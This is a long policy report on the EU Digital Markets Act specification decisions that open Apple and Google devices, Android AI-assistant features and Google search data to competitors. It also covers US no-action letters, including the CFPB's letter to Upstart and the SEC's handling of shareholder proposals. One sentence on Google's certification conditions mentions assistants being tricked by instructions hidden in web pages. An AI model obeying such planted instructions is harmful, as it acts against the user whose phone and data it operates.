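Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Apple and Google to give other companies "effective interoperability" with their phones, free of charge. Makers of products such as smartwatches or AI assistants must get access to the same hardware and software features that Apple's and Google's own products use. Engineers cannot tell from the phrase "effective interoperability" whether Apple must let a competitor's headphones pair as easily as AirPods, or which apps Google must let a rival assistant operate. The Commission answered such questions in two specification decisions for Apple in March 2025 and one for Google in July 2026. It issued Google a second decision the same day, on a separate duty to share search data.

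### Six months from opening to decision

The European Commission's *DMA.100220* (2026), the consultation page for the Android case, explains the procedure under Article 8(2). The Commission opens proceedings on a named gatekeeper's duty under Article 6 or 7, and its experts meet the gatekeeper's engineers and interested outsiders. Within three months, the Commission sends the gatekeeper preliminary findings with draft measures and its reasons for them. It publishes the draft and a summary of the reasons, and anyone may comment. Within six months of opening proceedings, it must adopt a final decision that binds the gatekeeper.

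In the Android case, the Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026, published its draft on 27 April and decided on 16 July. Outsiders had 16 days to comment. The Commission shows their comments to the gatekeeper but does not publish them, and it can base its decision only on comments that the gatekeeper may read. If a developer that depends on Google wants its criticism kept from Google, the Commission therefore cannot rely on that criticism.

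The European Commission explains that a specification decision does not determine whether the gatekeeper has broken the law, so it carries no fine. A non-compliance decision finds an infringement, orders the company to stop and can impose a fine. Google received both kinds of decision within eight days. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how businesses on Google Play direct customers to cheaper offers, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

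The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) notes that the Commission can find an infringement even when it has specified measures for a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper that ignores those measures also risks a fine.

The procedure's main attraction is speed. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that ordinary antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies. But the six-month limit applies only to the decision. Google's duties took effect in March 2024. The Commission opened the Android case almost two years later, and most of the changes are due in August 2027, nearly three and a half years after the duties began.

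### Nine features and a timetable for Apple

Apple first responded to Article 6(7) with a request form, which the legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez describes in Wolters Kluwer's *Interoperability by Design or Denial*. Apple could refuse a request because the work was too complex or because it thought the feature fell outside the law, and it promised developers only an update every 90 days. Developers also had no reliable way to learn whether Apple already offered what they needed.

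The European Commission opened two proceedings on 19 September 2024 and concluded both exactly six months later. One decision covers nine features that connect an iPhone to other devices. The table is based on the Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*.

| Feature | What other companies' products can do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | A watch shows iPhone notifications and lets the user react to them | 1 June 2026 |
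| Background execution | An app keeps working with its device while the user does something else | End of 2026 |
| Audio switching | Headphones move automatically between a phone and a computer | 1 June 2026, with one function a year later |
| Direct Wi-Fi | Devices exchange large files or video at high speed | iOS 26, with later updates |
| Close-range file transfer | Apps offer alternatives to Apple's AirDrop | End of 2026 |
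| Media casting | Apps offer alternatives to Apple's AirPlay | End of 2026 |
| Short-range radio (NFC) | An app loads payment card details onto a ring or bracelet | End of 2025 |
| Pairing | A new headset connects when the user holds it near the phone | 1 June 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | A device joins networks that the phone has saved | End of 2025, with more network data by 1 June 2026 |

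Apple must give other companies access to all nine features that is as effective as its own, without more cumbersome settings. It must also release any new function of these features to other companies when its own products get it.

The other decision covers requests for everything else. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to send a project plan. It must then finish development within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on difficulty, and the whole process may not exceed 24 months. If Apple refuses, it must give the developer reasons and inform the Commission. The developer can appeal to a review board inside Apple and then ask for conciliation by an independent expert, at Apple's expense if the developer is a small or medium-sized firm. The expert's recommendation is binding only if both sides agree to it.

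Fixed periods make it easy to prove that Apple is late, but they also entitle Apple to use all the time they allow. For example, the browser company Vivaldi's request for access to parental control settings was already pending, so the Commission's periods for it started on 19 March 2025. Apple's target of March 2026 was about twelve months later, apparently the full period allowed for work of medium difficulty.

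### What changed after the Apple draft

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaigns for software that anyone may use, study and change. In the consultation, FSFE (2025) asked for "interoperability by default", with public documentation of Apple's programming interfaces (APIs), the commands through which one program uses another. The final text gave it much less, and FSFE (2025) called it "a setback" that could normalise Apple's request system. FSFE's *DMA* also objects to the weaker documentation duties and the long deadlines.

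Comparing the final decision with Ribera Martínez's account of the draft supports part of this complaint. The draft would have required Apple to publish statistics on requests every six months, but the final decision requires them once a year. The draft would also have required Apple to tell developers which features it reserved for its own products. Under the final decision, a developer first has to ask about a feature, and Apple then makes the answer available to everyone. She counted eleven connectivity features in the draft, and the final decision has nine, though the Commission may have merged some of them.

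However, the draft had already accepted the request system, so the final decision did not take interoperability by default away from developers. It also kept the conciliation procedure, which meets part of FSFE's demand for help with disputes. The long deadlines are a more serious problem for volunteer projects, which can hardly plan when an answer may take two years to become a working feature. Competition Wave (2025), a competition researcher's blog, also found that the Commission had only partly adopted outsiders' suggestions.

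Apple objected to the measures, telling MacRumors (*Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'*, 2025) that they "wrap us in red tape" and forced it to give new features away to companies that did not face the same rules. In a paper published during the consultation, it had warned that the duty could expose people's private information, and named Meta as a company that would benefit. A Meta spokesman replied that the concerns had "no basis in reality". Neither company was a neutral judge of the risk, since Meta wanted the access and Apple wanted to keep it to itself.

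Apple's privacy argument is stronger for some features than for others. Notifications can contain private messages, and a list of saved Wi-Fi networks can reveal where someone has been. Quick pairing of headphones exposes much less. The European Commission maintains in *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) that the measures it specified for Apple fully respect privacy, security and the integrity of Apple's systems. The DMA lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect that integrity if it can justify them. According to Ribera Martínez's *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), the Commission reasoned in the Apple decision that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as further grounds for such measures and rejected them. Apple must still obey data protection law, but under this reading it cannot refuse access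 just because it considers another company less trustworthy.

The Commission describes specification as a formal regulatory dialogue. Ribera Martínez doubted this after seeing the Apple draft. She thought the Commission had simply stated the measures it wanted, and its consultation ran over the Christmas holidays, from 19 December to 9 January. The later changes suggest that the Commission did take some comments into account. But since it does not publish the comments, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular change came from Apple, the developers or the Commission itself.

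### Apple's progress and its court cases

Apple has challenged both decisions before the EU's General Court (cases T-354/25 and T-359/25). According to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025), Apple argues that the Commission exceeded its powers, breached the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and made errors in the technical measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing.

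Apple had also challenged Article 6(7) itself in an older case about its designation as a gatekeeper. FSFE's *DMA* explains that the General Court dismissed that case on 8 July 2026 and held that Apple could not use it to challenge the interoperability duty. The court therefore did not rule on whether the duty is lawful. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) notes that the dispute over specification continues. In May 2026 the court had allowed FSFE to intervene on the Commission's side in T-359/25. Kirkwood (2026), in *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple*, sees this as a small but telling change, because only the Commission can formally enforce the DMA.

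A court challenge does not suspend an EU decision unless the judges order a suspension, so Apple has had to begin the work. In December 2025 the Commission welcomed Apple's tests of new iPhone features for other companies' watches and headphones (Hirst, 2025, *Apple’s interoperability changes welcomed by EU DMA enforcer*). Two months earlier, the campaign groups Article 19 and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte had complained to the EU that Apple was still violating its interoperability duties (Agence Europe, *Two organisations file new complaint against Apple*). Three of the nine features are not due in full until the end of December 2026.

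### Opening Android to other AI assistants

The European Commission has now settled a question for Android much like the one LanguageTool asked Apple about rival AI assistants. Android runs on about 60% of mobile devices in the EU. The Commission's page on AI services, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists eleven features that Google has to open. Until now, most of the key ones have been available almost exclusively to Google's assistant, Gemini.

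| Purpose | Features open to any assistant | Features for which Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; voice activation | None |
| Understanding the user's situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context |
| Carrying out tasks | None | Direct actions in apps; operating apps through their screens; changing system settings |
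| Computing on the phone | AI models already installed; the assistant's own models; work in the background | None |

With these features, a rival assistant could find a flight number in the user's email during a phone call, or order the items on a shopping list while the user does something else. The user must consent to this access. Google must offer it free on all Android devices, including those of other manufacturers, and may not reserve it for the phone's default assistant. Google must also publish documentation and let developers test the features.

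The changes must arrive with the next major version, Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), gives the date as July 2027. The draft had set 1 January 2027 for most features and mid-2027 for the rest, according to Ribera Martínez's analysis, *All for One, and One for None* (Wolters Kluwer).

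The draft listed thirteen features. The two missing from the final list, proactive suggestions and access to Google's own apps, reappear as parts of other features, so the shorter list does not amount to two exemptions for Google. Google did gain the removal of one app: Ribera Martínez found Google Photos in the draft, but it is not among the eight apps the Commission now names, which include Gmail, Calendar and Maps.

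The think tank ITIF objected in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that the draft promoted competition between AI services, which are distinct from the operating system that the DMA regulates. This is unconvincing for voice activation, because Article 6(7) exists to help other services use features that the operating system controls, and Android controls the chip that listens. The objection is stronger for Gmail and Calendar, which are separate applications. The Commission responded by requiring access only through channels that belong to the operating system.

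### From a statutory phrase to a voice test

Starting an assistant by voice shows how the Commission turns "effective interoperability" into something an engineer can check. Nibeaudeau (2026), in *A big win for Android interoperability*, describes the problem from a competitor's perspective. He develops the Android app for Home Assistant, free software for controlling home devices, and the Commission consulted him.

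An Android phone detects "Hey Google" in two stages. A small model runs continuously on a low-power chip, the digital signal processor, in an isolated process with no network access. When it detects a possible match, a stronger model on the main processor checks it. Google and the phone's manufacturer can use the chip, but other developers cannot. Home Assistant therefore ran its own detection on the main processor, which raised battery use from about 1% to 15%. The microphone indicator also stayed on permanently, and users had to make Home Assistant their default assistant, which meant giving up Gemini.

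Each of these drawbacks corresponds to a requirement in the decision. Google must let other developers register their own wake word, run the first stage of detection on the chip if the phone has one, and confirm the result in a second stage. Detection must work with the screen off and in battery-saving mode, even if the developer's app doesn't hold the default role. Google must also provide documentation and testing tools without demanding a commercial agreement. An inspector can check most of these requirements by testing whether a phone meets them.

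How well the feature works is harder to judge. Access must be "equally effective" in ease of use, speed and energy consumption, so competitors' results have to be compared with Google's own. The inspector could run the same wake-word model through Google's route and through the one for competitors, with 1,000 new recordings for each. If the phone recognised 950 recordings through Google's route and 940 through the other, the gap could easily be chance, but 950 against 900 would almost certainly mean that the competitors' route is worse. Using the same model would stop Google from blaming the difference on the competitor's software. Outsiders would probably need Google's cooperation to run such a test.

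Ribera Martínez criticised the draft for setting no performance figures for voice activation, whereas the Apple decision specifies delay and bandwidth for direct Wi-Fi. She also found the final text looser. The draft had told Google to "create an API or open existing APIs" for registering wake words, but the decision requires only "the ability to enrol a sound model". She prefers the older wording because outsiders can call an API and compare its behaviour with its documentation. The newer wording has an advantage too, since Google could have met the older requirement with an API that works badly. Ideally the Commission would have required both the API and the ability to enrol a sound model.

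The number of assistants that can listen at once is also undecided. The draft let the chip's capacity limit this number and set no minimum, and the Commission says the final measures require nothing beyond what a device can already sustain. If a chip has room for only two wake words and Gemini uses one, two competitors may have to share the other. Google has until 1 August 2028, and Android 19, to let several assistants listen at once. Until then, a user who wants to call another assistant by voice may have to give up "Hey Google".

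### Security objections and certification by Google

Google warned that the decision would give outsiders "sensitive and powerful device permissions" and expose data "without user knowledge or consent" (quoted in Nibeaudeau). Apple (2026) also opposed the draft, citing the risk that voice activation would record people by accident. Apple has the same duty on the iPhone, so it had an interest in keeping the measures narrow, but accidental recording is a real risk with any device that listens continuously.

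The Commission replies that users must consent to access, that data protection and cybersecurity law still apply, and that Google can take strictly necessary protective measures. Nibeaudeau adds that the phone already has these capabilities and Google already uses them. His argument is good for voice activation, because the sealed-off process on the chip protects users better than his own workaround did. His argument is weaker for an assistant that operates other apps, because each additional company with such access gives attackers another possible target.

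The Commission seems to have accepted part of this concern. For five features, Google may require an assistant to meet conditions on privacy, security and integrity, and Google or an independent body will certify that it does. Google must publish draft conditions for consultation by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, and each application must be answered within four weeks. Google may not add commercial requirements.

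These five features probably matter most to a serious rival of Gemini, and Google will write the detailed criteria. According to Ribera Martínez, Google will also approve the independent certifiers and appoint the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. She contrasts this with the Apple decision, in which the Commission wrote that access "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". The explanation she finds more likely for the difference is that the Commission sees greater risks in AI assistants than in watches and headphones.

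That would justify certification, but not putting Google in charge of it. An independent body could have written the criteria, with Google supplying technical advice. Instead, competitors will have to challenge Google's conditions in the consultation or show afterwards that a refusal was discriminatory. They will also see less of Google's progress than under the draft, which would have made Google provide a public version of every implementation report. The final decision automatically requires one only for the final report on each feature, though the Commission can ask for public versions of the others.

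One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include being tricked by instructions hidden in a web page. This is the closest the Google and Apple decisions come to AI safety. They regulate access to platforms and set no requirements for a model's dangerous capabilities or how its developer tests them. An assistant could pass Google's certification even if the model behind it gave useful advice on building a weapon, because certification concerns the phone and its user's data. Article 55 of the AI Act covers whether the model's developer has dealt with that risk.

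### Search data for competitors and chatbots

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give other search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data about what people search for and click on. The European Commission's page on search data, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, reports that Google's earlier offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. Hardly any companies used it. After two years of talks, the Commission concluded that specification was the fastest way forward.

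Chatbots that search the web are now eligible to receive Google's search data. A recipient gets the queries, the language, the device type, the results that users viewed and clicked, and each result's position on the page. It does not get account details, search histories or exact times, and the data arrive at least seven days after the search. A chatbot company may use the data to improve how its product finds and ranks web pages, but not to train a general-purpose AI model or to copy Google's results systematically. Access lasts up to five years for each recipient.

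The Commission lists three main steps for anonymising the data:

- Google removes usernames, internet addresses and other details, so that nobody can readily connect two searches by the same person.
- It deletes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as passwords, street addresses and most full names.
- It makes the remaining details less precise, or deletes searches, until every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 users. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000.

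Unlike Google's earlier 30-user threshold, this method does not require many people to have entered the same query. Suppose only one person has ever asked whether tomatoes grow well beside an old walnut tree. Under the old threshold, Google would have withheld that query, although it reveals almost nothing about the person. Under the new method, Google can share it because the words are common and thousands of people in the region use the same kind of phone in the same language. Rare queries like this are especially useful to small search engines, which seldom see them.

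Google argues that the anonymisation is insufficient and could expose personal searches to its rivals (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). A few ordinary words can identify someone, for instance if they combine an illness with a workplace. The Commission relies on contracts to reduce this remaining risk to an "insignificant" level. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment and may not link them to other data or try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check the safeguards before access begins, again within six months, and then at least once a year.

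These precautions should deter a company that wants to keep its access, but they would help little after a theft. Google and the Commission ran several rounds of tests on the method, and the Commission can amend the measures if independent tests reveal a weakness. It would be better to run independent tests before the first transfer, because amending the measures cannot recover data that have already leaked.

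To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. Google may exclude companies under EU sanctions or controlled by a high-risk foreign state. A new start-up that has raised €5 million would have to wait until it had operated for two years.

The price covers Google's additional costs of sharing plus a reasonable return, but the charge for set-up costs could bring in much more or less than Google spent. Google divides these costs by the number of companies that have qualified or begun an audit within the first six months, and later arrivals pay the same share. If set-up costs €6 million and three companies are counted, each pays €2 million. If seven more join later, Google collects €20 million. If instead two of the first three drop out and nobody replaces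 them, it collects only €2 million.

Google must start sharing search data in January 2027. It has challenged both decisions at the General Court on privacy and security grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Digital Policy Alert records that Alphabet and Google Ireland filed the Android case, T-639/26, on 28 September 2026 and asked for full or partial annulment. Apple's cases from 2025 are still pending, so Google will probably have to comply for some time before the court rules, unless the court suspends the decisions. If Google wins, it can close the Android features again, but its competitors will already have learned from the search data.

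## No-action letters in financial regulation

No-action letters from US financial regulators are more limited than specification decisions. The regulator or its staff says only that it would not act against a company, and the company chooses when to ask and supplies the facts. In the best-known case involving AI, a lender obtained a letter for its machine-learning model but gave it up less than five years later because it wanted to change the model faster than the regulator could review the changes.

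### How a letter works at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, explains the procedure for investors in *No-Action Letters*. Anyone unsure whether a product, service or action would break federal securities law can ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter. Most replies describe the request, analyse the facts and discuss the relevant law. If the staff grant the request, they say they would not recommend enforcement action on the facts described. Under a federal rule, the SEC publishes requests and replies, with some exceptions.

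A typical early request came from a stockholder who wanted to sell shares without the expense of registering the sale. In *SEC No-Action Letters*, Lockhart describes the process as informal clearance, which the staff could grant or withhold at their discretion. In 1970 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, praised the process for its "administrative accessibility and pragmatism". It also wanted the SEC to tell the public more about the policies behind the answers.

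A no-action letter protects only the person who asked for it, and only if the facts are as described. The staff commit only to what they will recommend, so the commissioners who head the agency could still decide to act. A court has to interpret the law for itself, and an investor who loses money can still sue because they never agreed to the letter.

Published letters nevertheless influence many people who never asked for one. Lawyers look for a letter on facts similar to their client's plans and advise the client to stay close to those facts. After enough letters, an industry may be following detailed rules that no legislature passed and no court examined. Ropes & Gray's *Amy Longo Comments on Financial Regulators' Use of No-Action Letters* (2023) reports that courts have long been thought unable to review the letters, but that the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court had begun to challenge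 this view. The court had ruled for users of PredictIt, a political betting market, after another regulator's staff withdrew the letter that had allowed PredictIt to operate since 2014. Regulators may therefore have to justify withdrawing a letter, even if they reserved the right to do so.

### Upstart asks how much testing is enough

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, adopted a policy on no-action letters in February 2016. It issued its first letter in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart uses a model to decide whether applicants get a personal loan from a partner bank and at what interest rate. Besides the usual credit records, the model's inputs include where applicants studied, what degree they earned and where they work.

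The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A model can create legal risk for a lender without using any of these characteristics directly. For example, the school someone attended may predict repayment, but it can also correlate with race, so a lender that relies on it may reject more Black applicants without intending to.

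Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) accepts that the law's general principles are "clear enough". But the company could not tell whether it was doing enough to comply, since both the model and the pool of applicants would change. Upstart wrote that this uncertainty had made it harder to raise capital and had discouraged it from marketing its loans more widely. The compliance officer faces much the same uncertainty about Article 55.

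In its reply, the CFPB (2017) stated that its staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart's model under the Act. The letter was to last three years and had several conditions:

- Upstart had to keep testing the model for discrimination and share the results with the CFPB.
- It had to notify the CFPB before making new variables eligible for use.
- It could not claim that the CFPB had endorsed its product or found it legal.
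- If Upstart broke its commitments or had misstated important facts, the letter would cease to apply and the staff could recommend action over past conduct.

The staff could also modify or revoke the letter at any time for any reason, including a change to the product. They wrote that it was "not intended to be honored or deferred to in any way by any court". LexBlog's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform* (2017) notes that other agencies and private litigants remained free to act, so a rejected loan applicant could still sue.

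The letter did little to clarify the law for other lenders. The CFPB published it with Upstart's request, but the compliance plan, which set out how Upstart had to test the model, stayed confidential. Competitors could see that Upstart's testing satisfied the staff, but not what the testing involved. Publishing some of the plan may have revealed trade secrets, but the statistical tests and the size of disparity that required further analysis would probably have been safe to publish.

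### More approvals and lower interest rates

In exchange for the no-action letter's protection, Upstart gave the CFPB information that the agency might otherwise have struggled to get. Ficklin and Watkins (2019), two CFPB officials, published some of it in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning.

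Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual interest rate on approved loans was 3.57 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 16%. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every group the company tested by race, ethnicity and sex. Applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were approved about twice as often. The comparison for minority applicants, women and people aged 62 or over showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis" under the compliance plan.

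The CFPB disclosed important limits to the results. Upstart carried out the analysis, and the agency did not replicate it. The results combine the effects of the unusual data and the machine learning, so they don't show whether a lender could get the same gains without asking where people went to college. They apply to people who applied through Upstart, who may differ from other borrowers. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, and a weaker one would have made its real model look better.

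Even a perfect comparison with a traditional model would not show that applicants are treated equally. Suppose the traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the new model raises both rates by a quarter, to 50% and 25%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 to 25 percentage points.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns of this kind in February 2020, when it reported on loan offers it had obtained through Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. A test with a few invented applicants can't show how the model treats borrowers in general, but it does show that the choice of school could be expensive. Upstart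 later let a civil rights law firm examine the model under an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In 2021 the firm reported that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. That finding is compatible with the CFPB's figures, because a model can approve more people from a group than a traditional model would and still approve them less often than people from other groups.

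### A stronger letter and an early end

The CFPB revised its policy in September 2019 and granted Upstart a new 36-month letter in November 2020, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020). The new letter gave stronger protection than the 2017 one, in which staff had described only their own present intentions, and only about discrimination law. This time the CFPB itself undertook not to act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) notes that the commitment also covered its powers over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

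The conditions also became more demanding. Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model* reports that Upstart had to test regularly whether the model disadvantaged particular groups and how accurately it predicted repayment for each. Upstart also had to look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs. Other lenders could learn more from these conditions than from the public part of the first letter, since they could at least see what kinds of testing the CFPB expected.

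In its renewal application, Upstart (2020) reported that in 2019 its model had approved 44% more applicants than a traditional model, up from 27% the year before. It attributed the results to continued improvements to the model, which had gone through nine major versions and many minor ones since 2014 and by then used more than 800 variables. In 2017 the company had told the CFPB that it had no current plans to add variables.

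These frequent changes ended the arrangement. On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of variables. The agency wanted time to examine them, but Upstart asked to be released from the letter instead. According to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022), Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate during significant economic change. The CFPB ended the letter on 8 June, well over a year before it was due to expire.

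Both sides had a reasonable case. A credit model trained on years of low inflation can misjudge borrowers once prices and interest rates rise, so delaying an update could have harmed lenders and applicants. If each of the nine major versions had required a two-month review, Upstart would have spent 18 months of its first six years waiting. But new variables are also the most likely source of new discrimination, and the CFPB could hardly promise not to act on a model it had not examined.

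Upstart's decision also suggests that the letter had become less valuable to it. In 2017 its platform had produced about $1 billion of loans in total, and the company said legal uncertainty was scaring off investors. In 2021 alone its partner banks made $11.8 billion of loans. At that size, Upstart could afford to defend its model, and it preferred the freedom to change the model over keeping the letter.

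The CFPB had been losing interest too. In May 2022 it decided to put less emphasis on no-action letters and on its "sandbox", a related scheme for testing new products, because they had "proved to be ineffective", according to Banking Dive. In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals had objected to a sandbox order protecting Payactiv, which gives workers access to their wages before payday. They wanted the agency to regulate such advances as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). The CFPB abandoned its no-action policy in September 2022, then adopted a new one in January 2025, days before a change of administration. A company that builds its compliance around such letters therefore depends on a policy that can change with the agency's leadership.

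### AI on the shareholders' ballot

The SEC's staff have used no-action letters very differently for shareholder proposals. Under Rule 14a-8, shareholders who meet certain conditions can have a proposal included in the documents a company sends out before its annual meeting, so that all shareholders can vote on it. A company may exclude a proposal on specified grounds, for instance because it concerns "ordinary business" that managers should decide. Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask the staff for a no-action letter first, and got one about half the time, according to Stempel (2026).

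In January 2024 the staff refused such requests from Apple and Disney. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, had proposed that both companies report on how they use AI and on any ethical guidelines they follow. The companies argued that the proposal concerned ordinary business, but the staff thought the issue went beyond ordinary business. Apple's shareholders then rejected the proposal, though more than a third of the votes were in favour.

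The staff had not ordered Apple to hold a vote. Apple could have excluded the proposal anyway and defended itself in court. But *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026) explains that companies, investors and the firms that advise investors on voting accepted the staff's non-binding answers. There was also little time to sue after a proposal was submitted and before the documents were printed. In effect, the staff had decided whether AI policy was a proper subject for a shareholder vote, and other companies could expect the same answer.

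### What companies did when the answers stopped

On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the 2026 season. The SEC (2025) cited limited resources after a long government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion. If a company declared without qualification that it had a "reasonable basis" for the exclusion, the staff would reply that they did not object, relying solely on that declaration. About 95% of notices contained the declaration, according to Gerber and Gim.

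*Proxy Season Recap* (Sasfai, Goldberg and colleagues) found that companies gave notice of far fewer exclusions than before, though some investors had expected them to exclude almost all shareholder proposals. But the number of proposals that companies actually excluded hardly fell, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of company secretaries and other governance professionals.

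| Measure | 2025 season | 2026 season | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted (Society for Corporate Governance) | 864 | 726 | −16% |
| Requests or notices to exclude, November to May (Sasfai and colleagues) | 360 | 170 | −53% |
| Proposals excluded (Society for Corporate Governance) | 192 | 174 | −9% |
| Share of proposals excluded | 22% | 24% | +2 points |

The two counts cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that companies dropped many of the doubtful cases they would once have sent to the staff. In 2025 only about half of the requests led to an exclusion, because the staff refused some and companies withdrew others. In 2026 nearly every notice led to one. The staff might still have protected some of the proposals that companies excluded, but the totals don't show how many.

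The change in whose proposals companies tried to exclude was clearer. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, found that the share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026, *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*). Companies concentrated on individuals instead. One shareholder, John Chevedden, had submitted about 45% of the excluded proposals in Gerber and Gim's count. He is unusually active, but individuals are also much less likely than pension funds to sue.

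Some institutions sued companies for excluding their proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports five lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. Four New York City pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T agreed to a vote eight days later. New York State's pension fund persuaded a federal judge to order the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation. The judge in a case against UnitedHealth accepted the company's argument that the proposal was too broad and amounted to micromanagement.

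Three of the season's six lawsuits settled early and the other three had mixed results, so the courts did little to replace the guidance that the staff had stopped giving. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* reports that exclusions fell disproportionately on novel and revised proposals. A shareholder with a new question about AI has few earlier letters to cite and, without a large institution's budget, little chance of getting a judge to answer it.

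Excluding a proposal seldom hurt the company's directors. Most chairs of the responsible committees still received more than 90% of the vote, and Gerber and Gim attribute most of the weaker results to other complaints. Investor groups sued the SEC in March 2026, arguing that the new approach amounted to a change in the law that required public consultation.

On 14 August 2026, the staff stopped answering requests about shareholder proposals, even with the automatic letters, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). A month later, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed abolishing the rule and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), an investor advocate's appeal to Congress to oppose the plan, reports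 that comments closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. McRitchie objects that the SEC estimated savings of $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule.

### Would a letter work for a GPAI model?

A no-action letter depends on a description of what the company will do. Upstart's model had one purpose, a known group of users and a measurable outcome, but it still changed too often for the letter to cover it. A GPAI model is much harder to describe because its provider may update it every few weeks, customers connect it to their own tools and data, and people use it for things the provider never considered.

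Suppose the compliance officer asked the AI Office for a letter confirming that her company's tests satisfy Article 55, and described the tests, the safeguards and the expected uses. If a customer then found a way to use the model for cyberattacks, the facts would no longer match her description, and a letter on the CFPB's terms could lapse or be revoked in the very situation she was worried about. If the AI Office instead promised to honour the letter whatever happened, it would have approved a risk that nobody had assessed.

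Letters would work better for narrow questions whose answers do not depend on how people use the model. For example, the Commission's guidelines leave open whether a company that modifies a model with reinforcement learning must count the compute spent on generating attempts. A company could submit its figures and ask whether the AI Office would treat it as a provider. Another could ask whether a model that was exempt from outside testing can itself serve as the safe reference model for a successor. If the AI Office published its answers with the relevant facts and its reasons, other companies could apply them and critics could object to them. The short summaries of the Signatory Taskforce's meetings are of little use to either group.

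Such a letter would probably protect its recipient better in Europe than in the United States. Upstart still risked action by other agencies and lawsuits from applicants, whereas only the Commission can enforce the GPAI duties. A firm enough letter could also create expectations that EU law protects, so the AI Office would probably attach reservations like the CFPB's. These would reduce the risk to the AI Office of issuing letters, but would also make the letters less useful to recipients.

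It would also need enough staff to answer. The SEC's staff received hundreds of requests in a season and gave their workload as a reason to stop answering them. There are far fewer GPAI providers, but their questions would be more technical, and the officials answering them would also have to read the safety reports and investigate incidents. Once companies came to rely on the letters, suddenly ending them could favour those with the money to litigate, as it did among shareholders.

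### Waivers and supervised testing

Some governments have considered going beyond no-action letters. In September 2025 US senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the White House's science and technology office for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. A waiver suspends the rule itself, so it is a much larger concession than a no-action letter, which leaves the rule in force for courts and other parties to apply. Utah already offers a milder arrangement under a 2024 law, which lets the state sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" that may reduce an AI company's fines or give it time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty.

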